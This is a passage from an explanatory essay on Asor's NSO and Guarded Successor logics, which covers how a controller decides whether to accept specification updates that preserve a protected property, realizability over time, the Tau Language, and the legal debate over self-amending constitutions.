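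To apply the test to the warehouse robot, let h and m be uninterpreted constants of NSO, where 0 means "no" and any other value means "yes". The protected property P, "if h then not m", becomes "h = 0 or m = 0". Its complement {P}' is {h ≠ 0 and m ≠ 0}, which means the motor runs while a human is in the aisle.

| Proposed replacement u | u ∩ {P}' | Is u consistent? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| {m ≠ 0} | {h ≠ 0 and m ≠ 0}, which is not 0 | yes | reject |
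| {m = 0} | 0 | yes | accept |
| {m = 0 and m ≠ 0} | 0 | no | reject |
| {h = 0} | 0 | yes | accept |

The robot correctly rejects a motor that always runs and accepts one that never runs. It also accepts {h = 0}, which it cannot bring about, because the formula does not test realizability.

If u is a constraint to add to S, the controller applies the same test to {S} ∩ u. NSO can also express the whole update rule, with y for the specification that will be in force afterwards:

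If u ∩ {P}' = 0 and u ≠ 0, then y = u. Otherwise, y = {S}.

The controller adopts u if it passes and otherwise keeps S.

Elsewhere in the preprint, Asor describes a robot that checks whether a user's command is consistent with the robot's safety conditions, which is the weaker test u ∩ {P} ≠ 0. The replacement {m ≠ 0} would pass this test, because a running motor is compatible with P whenever the aisle is empty. Consistency is a reasonable test for a command that the robot will obey together with P, but a replacement for the specification must entail P.

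### Eliminating quantifiers

The decision procedure has to handle the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", which range over infinitely many elements. It removes them one at a time, replacing each quantified formula with an equivalent one that does not contain the quantified variable.

"For every x, A" is equivalent to "there is no x such that not A", so only "there is" needs a rule. The procedure rewrites the formula after "there is an x such that" as a series of alternatives joined by "or", and treats each alternative separately. Within an alternative, it combines all the equations into one, because two elements both equal 0 exactly when their union does. Conditions with ≠ do not combine in this way. The remaining question is whether there is an x such that

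f(x) = 0 and g₁(x) ≠ 0 and … and gₖ(x) ≠ 0.

George Boole showed that any expression built from x and constants with the three operations has a simple normal form. We can write f(x) as (a ∩ x) ∪ (b ∩ x'), where a is the value of f at 1 and b is its value at 0. Similarly, each gᵢ(x) is (cᵢ ∩ x) ∪ (dᵢ ∩ x'). Asor's elimination rule states that, in an atomless algebra, a suitable x exists if and only if

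a ∩ b = 0, and (a' ∩ cᵢ) ∪ (b' ∩ dᵢ) ≠ 0 for every i.

Formal Philosophy works out the case of a single ≠ condition in the same letters.

We can see why the rule works by picturing the elements as regions. The equation f(x) = 0 requires x to avoid a and include all of b, which is possible exactly when a and b do not overlap. The condition gᵢ(x) ≠ 0 requires part of cᵢ to lie inside x or part of dᵢ to lie outside x. Because x avoids a and includes b, any part of cᵢ inside x lies outside a, and any part of dᵢ outside x lies outside b, which gives the two terms of the rule.

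Several conditions may each require part of the same region, some inside x and others outside it. In an atomless algebra we can divide the region and give each condition its own piece, but in an algebra with atoms the region might be a single atom, which cannot be divided. When the base logic's algebra has atoms, Asor therefore also requires an algorithm that can determine whether a given element contains at least n distinct atoms.

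As an example, take the question whether any update passes the test and is also strictly stronger than P. Write p for {P}. An update u is strictly stronger than P if it entails P and some case satisfies P but not u, so the question is whether there is a u such that

u ∩ p' = 0 and u ≠ 0 and u' ∩ p ≠ 0.

1. The equation has f(u) = u ∩ p', so a = p' and b = 0. Then a ∩ b = p' ∩ 0 = 0, and the equation has solutions.
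2. The condition u ≠ 0 has c₁ = 1 and d₁ = 0. The rule gives (p ∩ 1) ∪ (1 ∩ 0) = p, so it requires p ≠ 0.
3. The condition u' ∩ p ≠ 0 has c₂ = 0 and d₂ = p. The rule gives (p ∩ 0) ∪ (1 ∩ p) = p, so it again requires p ≠ 0.

The variable u has disappeared, and such an update exists exactly when P is consistent. This would be wrong if p were an atom of the robot's 256-element algebra, because p would be nonzero but nothing would lie strictly between 0 and p. The finite robot could accept only two more non-redundant constraints, whereas in an atomless algebra a consistent specification can always become stricter and stay consistent. However, the robot may not be able to follow the stricter version.

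After the procedure removes every variable, only equations between constants remain, such as {A} ∩ {B}' = 0. The procedure decides these by testing the bracketed sentences for consistency.

The procedure always finishes, but it may take a very long time. Asor cites a 1980 result by Dexter Kozen, which implies that no algorithm can decide every first-order sentence about infinite Boolean algebras in polynomial time, even when 0 and 1 are the only constants. A controller built on NSO might therefore have to impose a time limit and reject any update it has not finished checking.

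### What the test can distinguish

Elimination also shows that NSO can express little about a single sentence. A formula about u that contains no constants other than 0 and 1 reduces to a combination of "u = 0" and "u = 1". It can express whether u is a contradiction, valid or neither, but it treats all sentences that are neither alike.

A formula that also contains P can distinguish more cases. By elimination, all that matters about u is whether it covers none, part or all of {P}, and likewise for {P}'. If P is neither contradictory nor valid, there are nine possible combinations. The update test accepts the two in which u covers part or all of {P} and none of {P}'.

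The replacements {m = 0} and {h = 0} belong to the same one of these nine kinds, because both are consistent and strictly stronger than P. So no formula that mentions only P can accept {m = 0} and reject {h = 0}, although the robot can obey only {m = 0}. A designer could separate this pair by mentioning more sentences in the test. But if the robot has an input and an output that none of those sentences mention, the same problem arises with them in place of h and m. Realizability therefore needs a separate procedure, which Asor supplies in Guarded Successor, the extension of NSO to sequences over time.

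### How NSO avoids Tarski's theorem

Tarski's undefinability theorem depends on the diagonal lemma, which requires a formula that describes the result of inserting a name into a given formula. In NSO, a bracketed sentence is an element of an algebra, and the only operations on it are ∩, ∪ and complement. No combination of them takes a sentence apart or inserts one expression into another. NSO therefore drops the assumption that a sentence's name gives access to its symbols.

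The diagonal lemma is false for NSO. Suppose there were a sentence D equivalent to "{D} = 0", the claim that D is inconsistent. Both sides of that equation are fixed elements, so its truth value does not depend on the values of the uninterpreted constants. If the equation is true, then D is valid and {D} = 1, which contradicts {D} = 0. If the equation is false, then D is equivalent to a false statement, so {D} = 0, which makes the equation true, again a contradiction. Therefore no such D exists.

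Because NSO lacks such sentences, it can contain a limited truth predicate. The equation {A} = 1 means that A holds for all values of the uninterpreted constants. If A has no uninterpreted constants outside its brackets, its truth doesn't depend on their values, so {A} = 1 holds exactly when A does. This is Tarski's condition on a truth predicate, and it leads to no contradiction because NSO has no liar sentence. The condition fails for a sentence such as "c₁ = 0", which can be true for a particular value of c₁ without being true for all values.

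The drawback is that NSO cannot express anything that depends on how a sentence is written. A sentence cannot name itself in brackets, because it would have to contain a copy of itself as well as the brackets. A hospital could not use NSO to require that updates be shorter than a thousand characters, avoid a certain word or come with a proof of a certain form. Two equivalent specifications are the same value even if one is easy to read and the other fills a hundred pages. Enforcing such rules requires a separate program that inspects the text before NSO receives it.

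One benefit is that a sender cannot get a forbidden update past the test by rewording it, because equivalent wordings are the same element and get the same result.

Tarski's hierarchy of languages keeps the spelling of sentences. It avoids the liar sentence because each level has a truth predicate only for sentences of lower levels.

NSO's brackets resemble these levels, since a sentence can quote only sentences with fewer layers of brackets than it has. But NSO's variables have no such restriction. If the hospital's rule begins "for every update u", u ranges over all the sentences of NSO, including the rule itself and sentences with more layers of brackets. In Tarski's hierarchy, a rule about the truth of updates would apply only to updates from lower levels, so the hospital would need a new rule for each further level. Statements in the hierarchy can still be about wording, length and proofs,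 which NSO cannot express. The unrestricted variables are an advantage for a controller that must judge updates written in its own language, provided that its designers care about what an update permits and not how it is expressed.

### Evidence for Asor's claims

Some parts of NSO are better supported than others. Tarski's theorem on atomless algebras is a standard result, and Jeřábek includes it in university lecture notes, along with the existence of quantifier elimination. Asor presents his elimination rule as extending earlier work, which covered expressions whose only constants are 0 and 1, to expressions with any constants. This extension is not in doubt, because elimination already works for formulas with several variables, and constants can replace the variables that remain.

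The claim that NSO can take its own sentences as values rests on the 2024 preprint. Asor outlines this step briefly and calls the induction on layers of brackets easy to see, but doesn't give a full proof. The outline appears sound, since each layer needs only facts about the layers inside it, and the finished algebra is atomless, as the argument assumes. A published proof would still be valuable, especially since the language is meant to control which updates a machine accepts.

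Asor thanks Enrico Franconi, Paweł Parys and Lucca Tiemens for reviewing the material, but no journal or conference seems to have published a peer-reviewed version of the preprint, and no independent verification of its proofs seems to have appeared. Formal Philosophy's tutorial explains the formulas but doesn't check the proofs. IDNI, Asor's company, has built software that accepts nested sentences as constants and has commands for testing satisfiability and eliminating quantifiers. Readers can use it to try examples, but it is not an independent check, and successful examples would not prove that the method is correct for every sentence.

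## Checking an update against all future inputs

A running system receives one input after another, and an output that its rules permit now can leave it with no permitted output later. Suppose a sender who wants the warehouse robot's motor to stop before anyone arrives gives the robot the rule "if the motor was on a moment ago, no human is in the aisle now". While the motor is off, the rule lets the robot turn it on or leave it off, whether or not a human is in the aisle, so the single-step test finds a permitted output for every input. But if the robot turns the motor on and a human walks in a moment later, the robot breaks the rule whatever it outputs.

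The robot can be sure of obeying the rule only if it never starts its motor. To find this out before adopting the rule, a controller has to check each permitted output against every sequence of inputs that might follow. In Guarded Successor (GS), Asor does this by repeating a calculation until its result stops changing.

### Inputs, outputs and time-compatibility

At each moment n, the system receives an input xₙ and then gives an output yₙ. In GS, both are elements of an atomless Boolean algebra. The simplest kind of GS specification is a formula that must hold at every moment and that mentions only the current moment and a fixed number of earlier ones. Asor calls this restriction bounded lookback. With a lookback of one moment, the formula can mention xₙ₋₁, xₙ, yₙ₋₁ and yₙ. With a lookback of d moments, it can mention 2d + 2 variables, one input and one output for each of the d + 1 moments.

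A system with bounded lookback can still retain information indefinitely by keeping it in its outputs. Formal Philosophy's *Tau Language (invariants first, then execution)* (2026), a tutorial on the software that implements GS, gives the example of a subway turnstile with an output that is 0 when locked and 1 when unlocked. A coin changes the output to 1, a push changes it to 0, and otherwise it keeps its previous value. The specification looks back only one moment, but a turnstile unlocked by a coin an hour ago is still unlocked if nobody has pushed it since.

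A program is time-compatible if its outputs up to any moment depend only on the inputs up to that moment. Every program that runs on a real machine has this property, since it cannot read inputs that have not arrived. But a specification can relate an output to a later input, and then there may be no time-compatible program that satisfies it.

A specification is realizable over unlimited time if some time-compatible program satisfies it at every moment, whatever the inputs. The order of the quantifiers expresses the restriction on future inputs:

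for every x₀ there is a y₀ such that for every x₁ there is a y₁ such that for every x₂ there is a y₂, and so on.

Here y₀ comes before x₁, so the same y₀ must work for every x₁. If the formula began "for every complete sequence of inputs there is a complete sequence of outputs", y₀ could depend on x₁, which the system has not yet received when it outputs y₀.

GS can also fix the order of events within a moment. Asor's example is a machine that receives keyboard input, then chooses a memory state, then receives network input. The memory state may depend on what the user has just typed but not on the network message that follows.

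### The recurrence

Let φ be a specification with a lookback of one moment. Write x₀ and y₀ for the previous input and output, x₁ and y₁ for the current ones, and x₂ and y₂ for the next ones. Asor defines a series of formulas φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on:

φ₁(x₀, x₁, y₀, y₁) = φ(x₀, x₁, y₀, y₁)

φₙ₊₁(x₀, x₁, y₀, y₁) = φ(x₀, x₁, y₀, y₁) and for every x₂ there is a y₂ such that φₙ(x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂).

The formula φ₁ means the current output is permitted. φ₂ means the current output is permitted and, whatever input comes next, the system will have a permitted output for it. φ₃ extends this guarantee to the next two inputs, φ₄ to the next three, and so on.

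For the robot's new rule, the calculation goes as follows, with h for a human in the aisle and m for a running motor.

1. φ₁ is the rule itself, "if m₀ then not h₁".
2. φ₂ adds that for every h₂ there is an m₂ such that "if m₁ then not h₂". Since a human may be present at the next moment, this holds only if m₁ is off. So φ₂ is "if m₀ then not h₁, and not m₁".
3. φ₃ adds that for every h₂ there is an m₂ that satisfies φ₂. If m₁ is off, the robot can satisfy φ₂ by keeping m₂ off as well. So φ₃ is equivalent to φ₂.

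All later formulas are equivalent to φ₂ too, because each one comes from its predecessor by the same calculation. So φ₂ is the fixed point, which Asor writes as φ∞. It contains the conclusion that the original rule left implicit, that the motor must stay off.

The specification is realizable exactly when

for every x₀ there is a y₀ such that for every x₁ there is a y₁ such that φ∞(x₀, x₁, y₀, y₁).

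This is because if φ∞ holds now, then for every next input there is an output for which it holds again, so the system can continue forever. The robot's rule is therefore realizable, but the resulting robot never moves, which the sender may not expect.

The same formula can run the system. At each moment, the machine substitutes the known values into φ∞ and solves for the current output. If it used φ instead, it might start the motor and then have no permitted output at the next moment.

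When a controller adopts an update in the middle of a run, its earlier outputs are already fixed. Suppose the hospital's cabinet outputs the set of medicines it will dispense, and the proposed specification is "the set never grows and is never empty". Starting with a full cabinet, the system can satisfy this forever by keeping the set unchanged. But if the cabinet has already withdrawn every medicine, the set is empty and cannot grow, so no output is permitted. The controller must therefore also check that for every next input, some output, together with the actual last input and output, satisfies φ∞. Asor's fixed-point theorem covers this case because it applies after any history, not only at a fresh start.

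### Why the calculation ends

Each round adds a quantified x₂ and y₂, but quantifier elimination removes them. So every φₙ is equivalent to a formula whose only variables are x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁.

Four elements of a Boolean algebra divide it into at most 2⁴ = 16 regions, because each region lies inside or outside each of the four. If φ contains no constants other than 0 and 1, a formula without quantifiers can express only which of these regions are empty. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns of empty and nonempty regions, and each formula corresponds to the set of patterns it permits, so there are only finitely many formulas up to equivalence. Other constants in φ divide the regions further, but eliminating quantifiers only combines constants already in φ, so the number of formulas stays finite. Asor calls a theory weakly ω-categorical when it has this property for every finite choice of variables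 and constants.

Each formula φₙ₊₁ also entails φₙ, because a system that can be sure of continuing for n + 1 moments can be sure of continuing for n. Each round therefore either removes patterns from the permitted set or leaves it unchanged. The set is finite, so the calculation must reach a fixed point.

Whether the calculation reaches a fixed point depends on the kind of values the outputs can take. If the specification is "each output is smaller than the previous one" and the outputs are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, then φ₂ requires y₁ to be at least 1, φ₃ requires it to be at least 2, and this minimum keeps rising. Every φₙ has solutions, because a system can start from a large enough number, but no system can continue for ever, and the calculation never reaches a fixed point.

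If the outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, the formulas are satisfiable up to φ₂₅₅, but φ₂₅₆ is false. A controller that checked only the first hundred moments would find nothing wrong with the specification.

In an atomless Boolean algebra, "smaller" means "strictly below". φ₂ requires y₁ to be nonzero, since nothing is strictly below 0. φ₃ requires a nonzero element strictly below y₁. Every nonzero element of an atomless algebra has one, so φ₃ is equivalent to φ₂, and the output can keep shrinking forever without reaching 0.

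### A rule that requires prediction

Suppose a message proposes that the hospital's cabinet should always display the card number that the next person will present. The specification is that the previous output equals the current input, or yₙ₋₁ = xₙ.

Many complete histories satisfy the proposal. For example, if the inputs are a, b, c and d, the outputs can be b, c and d, followed by whatever input arrives next. A consistency test that searches for one satisfying history would therefore accept it.

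The recurrence rejects it in two rounds.

1. φ₁ is y₀ = x₁.
2. φ₂ is y₀ = x₁ and for every x₂ there is a y₂ such that y₁ = x₂.

The choice of y₂ makes no difference, because the equation y₁ = x₂ does not contain it. The second condition therefore requires a single y₁ to equal every possible x₂. The algebra has more than one element, so this is impossible and φ₂ is false.

Moving the delay to the other side gives "the current output equals the previous input", or yₙ = xₙ₋₁. Then φ₂ adds that for every x₂ there is a y₂ equal to x₁, which is always true. So φ₂ is equivalent to φ₁, and the specification is realizable. The display can show the previous person's card number but not the next person's.

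### A conflict that takes several moments to appear

Now let xₙ be the set of medicines under recall on day n and yₙ the set that the cabinet dispenses that day. The value 0 is the empty set and 1 is the full set. The current specification S is

yₙ ≤ yₙ₋₁ and xₙ ∩ yₙ = 0.

In other words, a medicine that the cabinet has withdrawn never returns, and the cabinet never dispenses a medicine under recall. S is realizable because the cabinet can always dispense nothing. The calculation ends immediately because y₂ = 0 satisfies S for every x₂.

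The proposed update U is "if xₙ = 0 then yₙ = 1", so the cabinet dispenses everything on a day without recalls. U is also realizable by itself, because the cabinet can dispense everything every day. S and U do not conflict on the first day, when the cabinet is full, because the cabinet dispenses everything if there is no recall and withdraws at least the recalled medicines if there is one.

Let φ be "S and U".

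1. φ₁ requires y₁ ≤ y₀ and x₁ ∩ y₁ = 0, and if x₁ = 0 then y₁ = 1.
2. φ₂ adds that for every x₂ there is a suitable y₂. If x₂ is not 0, then y₂ = 0 is suitable. If x₂ is 0, then U requires y₂ = 1 and S requires y₂ ≤ y₁, so y₁ must be 1. φ₂ is therefore "φ₁ and y₁ = 1". Because x₁ ∩ y₁ = 0, it follows that x₁ = 0, and because y₁ ≤ y₀, it follows that y₀ = 1.
3. φ₃ requires that for every x₂ there is a y₂ satisfying φ₂ at the next moment. But φ₂ requires the input at that moment to be 0, and x₂ could be any set. So φ₃ is false.

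The controller rejects the update because a conflict arises when a recall is followed by a day without one. The recall makes the cabinet withdraw a medicine for good, but on the next day U requires the cabinet to dispense it.

The sender may have meant only that the cabinet should not withdraw medicines without a reason. The update "if xₙ = 0 then yₙ = yₙ₋₁" expresses this. Combined with S, it always leaves a permitted output, because on a day without recalls the set stays the same, and on any other day the cabinet can remove just the recalled medicines. Here φ₂ is equivalent to φ₁, and the controller can accept the update.

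### Comparing two specifications over time

A replacement must also entail the protected property P at every moment. Comparing the formulas directly can give the wrong answer, because a formula may permit outputs that a system could never safely choose.

The robot's new rule, "if the motor was on a moment ago, no human is in the aisle now", shows the difference. Let P again be "if h then not m". The rule alone does not entail P, because if the motor was off a moment ago, the rule permits the motor to run now with a human in the aisle. But any program that obeys the rule forever keeps its motor off after every input, and so satisfies P. The fixed point includes "not m₁", so it entails P.

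Asor's test accordingly compares fixed points. For specifications φ and ψ with a lookback of one moment, it is

for all x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁, if φ∞(x₀, x₁, y₀, y₁) then ψ∞(x₀, x₁, y₀, y₁).

If this holds, every time-compatible program that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. The converse can fail, although Asor states that it holds. Let φ be "yₙ = 1, and yₙ₋₁ = 1 unless xₙ = 0", and let ψ be "yₙ₋₁ = 1 and yₙ = 1". A program must output yₙ₋₁ before it receives xₙ, which may not be 0, so it can satisfy φ only by always outputting 1. This is also the only way to satisfy ψ. But φ∞ is equivalent to φ, so it permits x₁ = 0, y₀ = 0 and y₁ = 1, which ψ∞ rules out. The test therefore gives the wrong result that φ does not entail ψ.

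This error can make a controller reject a good update but never accept a bad one. The test can avoid it by excluding any pair of previous input and output after which some next input would leave no output satisfying φ∞. No program that obeys φ would produce such a pair.

A more dangerous mistake is to reuse the earlier shortcut, in which A entails B exactly when "A and not B" is inconsistent, but replace "inconsistent" with "unrealizable". Suppose A permits everything and B is "whenever the input is 1, the output is 1". A does not entail B. But "A and not B" requires that at some moment the input be 1 and the output be something else. No program can guarantee this, since the input might never be 1, so "A and not B" is unrealizable. A controller using the modified shortcut would conclude that A entails B and could accept a replacement that drops the protected property.

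The shortcut does work if we treat specifications as sets of programs. The complement of B is then the set of programs that violate B for at least one sequence of inputs. A entails B when no program belongs to both A and this complement.

The same interpretation improves the update test from NSO. In NSO, u ≠ 0 meant only that u was consistent, and the controller accepted "there is never a human in the aisle" as a new specification. In GS, a specification of the form "always φ" equals 0 when no time-compatible program satisfies it. No program can keep humans out of the aisle by choosing its outputs, so this specification equals 0 and the controller rejects it.

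A GS specification can therefore apply NSO's update rule at every moment, with the proposed specification as the input xₙ and the specification then in force as the output yₙ:

If xₙ ∩ {P}' = 0 and xₙ ≠ 0, then yₙ = xₙ. Otherwise, yₙ = yₙ₋₁.

This rule gives exactly one output for every input, so it is realizable. If the first specification is realizable and entails P, the same is true of every later one, because each is either a proposal that passed the test or the specification already in force. However, the condition xₙ ≠ 0 only guarantees that some program satisfies the proposal from a fresh start. A machine that has already been running would also need to check the proposal against its last inputs and outputs.

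### The size of the calculation

Asor gives an upper bound of

2^(2^(k·2ⁿ))

on the number of formulas up to equivalence, where n is the number of free variables and k is the number of constants. The variables produce 2ⁿ regions, and combining them with the constants gives k·2ⁿ conditions of the form "this region is empty". Each condition holds or fails, so there are 2^(k·2ⁿ) patterns, and a formula can permit any set of patterns.

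| Variables n, with k = 1 | Conditions k·2ⁿ | Patterns | Bound on the number of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | about 2 × 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ |

The case k = 1 covers specifications with no constants other than 0 and 1. If a specification has another constant c, elimination can also produce its complement c'. For the bound to hold, k should count the separate regions into which the constants divide the algebra, so a single constant c gives k = 2.

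With one input and one output, looking back one moment already requires four variables. The bound for four variables has 19,729 digits, but the calculation does not go through all those formulas. Every round before the last removes at least one permitted pattern, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of patterns. At least one region must be nonempty, so four variables allow 65,535 patterns and therefore at most 65,536 rounds. The cabinet example, which has four variables, took three rounds.

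Even this smaller limit grows very quickly. With one input, one output and a lookback of two moments, there are six variables and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns. With two inputs, two outputs and a lookback of one moment, there are eight variables and about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷ patterns.

The running time, which none of these figures gives, depends on how many rounds the specification requires and how long each round takes to eliminate quantifiers and recognize equivalent formulas. Asor gives the triple-exponential bound as an upper limit for GS but reports no measurements. The bound guarantees that the check ends, but a controller with a deadline would need measurements on specifications like its own.

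### Comparison with linear temporal logic

Computer scientists have studied the same problem as reactive synthesis, which is constructing a program that satisfies a specification whatever inputs arrive. Alonzo Church posed a version of it in 1957. Most later work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL to computer science in 1977, and in 1989 he and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from LTL is decidable but complete for doubly exponential time.

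A standard method translates the LTL formula into an automaton and solves a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. For a rule that must always hold, the solver repeatedly discards positions from which the environment can force a violation. The GS recurrence has the same structure, with formulas in place of sets of positions. Asor's decision procedure is closely related to these games, though it does not use automata. He describes it as unrelated to automata or to any other method he knows. The procedure's main novelty is that it handles an infinite range of values, which can include specifications.

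Variables in ordinary LTL can only be true or false. Researchers have extended LTL to richer data, but the extended logics often lose decidability. One such extension, Temporal Stream Logic, separates the control of a system from operations on its data. Formal Philosophy notes that synthesis from this logic is undecidable in general.

LTL is more flexible about time than GS. It can express "every request eventually receives an answer" by placing "eventually" inside "always". GS cannot express this directly, because a formula that relates several moments must specify exactly how far apart they are. A designer can instead require an answer by a deadline, such as within ten moments.

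GS can express the requirement that an event happen at least once. Asor handles such requirements by adding an output flag that records whether the event has happened yet. At each moment, the running system checks whether it can cause the event without violating the rest of the specification, and it causes the event once. Without a deadline, though, there is no limit on how long the system may wait.

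### The Tau Language

Asor's company, IDNI, is implementing GS as the Tau Language. A September 2024 development update from Tau Net (2024), the company's blockchain project, reported that a senior developer was working on the "PHI Infinity construct", which appears to be the fixed point φ∞. The team was preparing an alpha release at the time.

By April 2025, IDNI's documentation described a command-line program for Linux and Windows. Its `sat` command tests whether a specification is satisfiable, `normalize` simplifies it, and `run` executes it. A specification combines statements that begin with "always" or "sometimes", and a statement with neither word counts as "always".

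A Tau specification reads another specification through an input stream. In the 2025 syntax, the declaration `tau i1 = console` creates the input stream i1, whose values are Tau formulas that the user types. A similar declaration can read them from a file. IDNI describes each formula's value as the set of all programs that satisfy it. The running specification can compare a proposal with the protected property by testing an equation such as `i1[t] & {P}' = 0`, where P stands for the property's text and t for the current moment.

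According to Formal Philosophy, a satisfiable Tau specification must be able to run indefinitely for every input stream without using future inputs. If `sat` has that meaning, using it to test "A and not B" is the faulty shortcut described above, so an engineer should not check entailment this way.

When a specification permits several programs, the software chooses one. Formal Philosophy adds that the choice is deterministic. The cabinet's original specification S would let the software choose a program that withdraws every medicine on the first day. To exclude this, an engineer has to add a rule, such as the update that keeps the set unchanged on days without recalls.

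The language can express the decision to accept an update, but carrying it out is a separate step. A specification can output the text or value of the version that should be in force, but the interpreter keeps running the specification it started with. Neither IDNI's documentation of April 2025 nor Formal Philosophy's tutorial of April 2026 describes a command by which a running specification replaces itself. In the tutorial, a surrounding program handles parsing, runs the main loop and feeds outputs back into inputs. That program would also have to load an accepted specification. The hospital must therefore trust the program too, since it could load the wrong version or fail to act on the decision.

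The 2025 documentation lists two known problems. Simplifying Boolean equations is slow in a few cases, and one simplification method can make formulas grow too large later. Planned work included faster normalization and support for redefining recurrence relations. By April 2026, the language also had bitvectors (fixed-length strings of bits that can represent numbers such as 0 to 255) and a newer syntax for declaring streams.

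A product built on the language comes closer to live updating. IDNI's *Formal policy-semantics cage for HTTP 402 agentic payments (x402 + MPP)* describes software that checks payments by AI agents against a company's rules. The version available in April 2026 could test a new rule for contradictions with the existing ones, apply pointwise revision and continue without a restart. The revision code is in the product's server, not in a Tau specification that rewrites itself. Specifications that reason about other specifications were still planned for the product's second version, although the language already accepted specifications as values.

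The product's problem is also easier than the warehouse robot's. The product can always refuse a payment, so it has a permitted output for every input, and testing the rules for consistency is mostly enough. IDNI claims that its Tau-based prover decides consistency for five types of rule in under 30 milliseconds, but does not say how complex the tested rules were, and no independent measurement appears to exist. The figure is for consistency between rules, so it says little about how long the GS recurrence would take. For rules that combine arithmetic with time, the product uses a different solver, Z3, and checks only a limited number of moments. A check that stopped after a hundred moments would miss the fault in the decreasing counter from 0 to 255.

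IDNI has a commercial interest in these claims. It holds a US patent that names Asor as the inventor, and it sells commercial licences for the payment product. Asor's 2024 preprint permits free personal, educational and academic use of the methods but excludes writing open-source software for distribution. The payment product has broader terms, with an open-source licence and a free patent grant for open-source implementations that conform to IDNI's proposed standard. IDNI also plans to use the language in Tau Net, where participants would change the network's rules by submitting specifications.

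## Rules and commands that refer to their own adoption

A GS specification can use an update rule to judge proposals at every moment, but nobody can propose a replacement for the rule itself. If somebody could, the rule would partly determine whether it stays in force. Lawyers faced this problem before programmers did, because most written constitutions contain a clause on how to amend them, and that clause is itself part of the constitution.

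### Can an amendment clause amend itself?

Suppose a constitution requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, and three quarters of them ratify a new amendment clause that lowers the threshold to two thirds. In 1969 the Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that such a change is logically impossible. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, sets out the argument in three lines, which for this example are as follows.

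1. An amendment is valid if and only if at least three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. At least three quarters of the states have ratified a new clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if at least two thirds of the states ratify it.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, so an amendment is valid if and only if at least two thirds of the states ratify it.

Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other about any amendment that 70 percent of the states ratify. Ross believed that a new law is valid only if it follows validly from existing law. A conclusion that follows validly from true premises cannot contradict any of them, so he concluded that an amendment clause cannot amend itself.

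The philosopher Peter Suber examines this argument at book length in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). The inference has the form "if A then B; A; therefore B", which is always valid, so a contradiction in the conclusion must come from the premises. Suber's chapter *Self-Application* calls the inference invalid, on the assumption that its premises are consistent with each other, but Ratti locates the fault better when he writes that at least one premise must be false. Line 1 is the obvious candidate, because it has no date and so applies for ever.

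Ross also thought that self-reference is always meaningless. He argued that if we replace the words "this sentence" with the sentence they refer to, the words appear again inside the replacement, and the process never ends. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has a clear meaning because it also refers to other things. Ross then narrowed his claim to sentences that refer only to themselves, and as Suber points out, the narrower claim does not apply to amendment clauses.

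Countries do replace their amendment clauses, and Ross explained this by placing an unwritten norm above every constitution. The norm is to obey the authority the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on. The new clause contradicts the old one but not the norm, and the norm makes it valid. Ross treated the norm as unchangeable, since changing it would require a still higher norm.

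Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, objects that the only evidence for this norm is Ross's need for it. Wanting to avoid a contradiction might justify enacting such a norm, but it does not show that one is already in force. This objection is convincing for law but not for machines. The hospital's controller runs inside a program that loads the specification in force and later loads the successor that this specification accepts. An engineer can point to the lines of code that do this, so a machine may have the norm that Ross posited.

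In his 1964 essay *Self-Referring Laws*, Hart had replied to an earlier version of the argument. He doubted that a legislature deduces anything when it passes a law. He also argued that the two clauses do not conflict, because people use the old procedure until the new one replaces it, and then use the new one.

Suber accepts Hart's doubt about deduction but rejects his argument about time. He points out that if only the consequences of existing law could become law, no legislature could enact anything new, because those consequences would already be law. In his view, a rule is ultimately law because officials and the public accept it, and they can accept a change that logicians find contradictory. When he wrote, 47 American states had amended the amendment clauses of their constitutions, and no court had struck down any of these changes.

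This account describes law well, but the controller cannot use it. Nobody is present at night to accept or refuse a change for it, and a contradictory specification would entail every statement. The controller therefore needs a version of the change that contains no contradiction.

### Dating the rules

Ross rejected the argument about time. He granted that two laws cannot conflict legally if they are never in force together, but he held that their contents still contradict each other, which is why the later law has to displace the earlier one. He thought it would not help even to write into the old clause that it holds only until its own procedure decides otherwise.

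We can test this by adding dates. Let Cₙ be the amendment clause in force on day n, and let the following transition rule connect one day with the next:

If a proposed clause satisfies the requirements of Cₙ on day n, it becomes Cₙ₊₁. Otherwise, Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ.

Suppose C₅ is the three-quarters clause, and on day 5 three quarters of the states ratify the two-thirds clause. The transition rule then implies that C₆ is the two-thirds clause. Dating the premise and the conclusion removes the contradiction, because the premise is about day 5 and the conclusion is about day 6. They are as consistent as "the cabinet was open on day 5" and "the cabinet was shut on day 6".

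Suber, in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, concedes that careful dating will probably achieve this, but he thinks Ross still has another objection, which he calls "transtemporal validation", a term from the legal philosopher John Finnis. The objection is that on day 6 the new clause draws its authority from a clause that is no longer in force, whereas the conclusion of a deduction loses its support once we withdraw a premise. But the premise of the dated argument is that the three-quarters clause was in force on day 5, and this is still true on day 6, so no premise has been withdrawn.

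The dated argument does need the transition rule. Eugenio Bulygin, whom Ratti discusses, says that the old and new clauses belong to different "momentary constitutions". Ratti answers that Bulygin assumes the new clause replaces the old one rather than taking effect alongside it. It replaces the old one only if the legal order contains a rule that later law prevails, or if the new clause expressly repeals the old. Ratti is right, because without a transition rule both clauses could be in force on day 6.

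The transition rule can be part of the constitution. Rhode Island's constitution binds everyone "till changed by an explicit and authentic act of the whole people", and Suber found no other American state whose constitution declares itself valid until amended. But if the rule is in the clause being changed, each new version of the clause has to repeat it, or the next change would be undetermined. Ross instead kept the rule outside the constitution.

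### Nomic, Tezos and τ-chain

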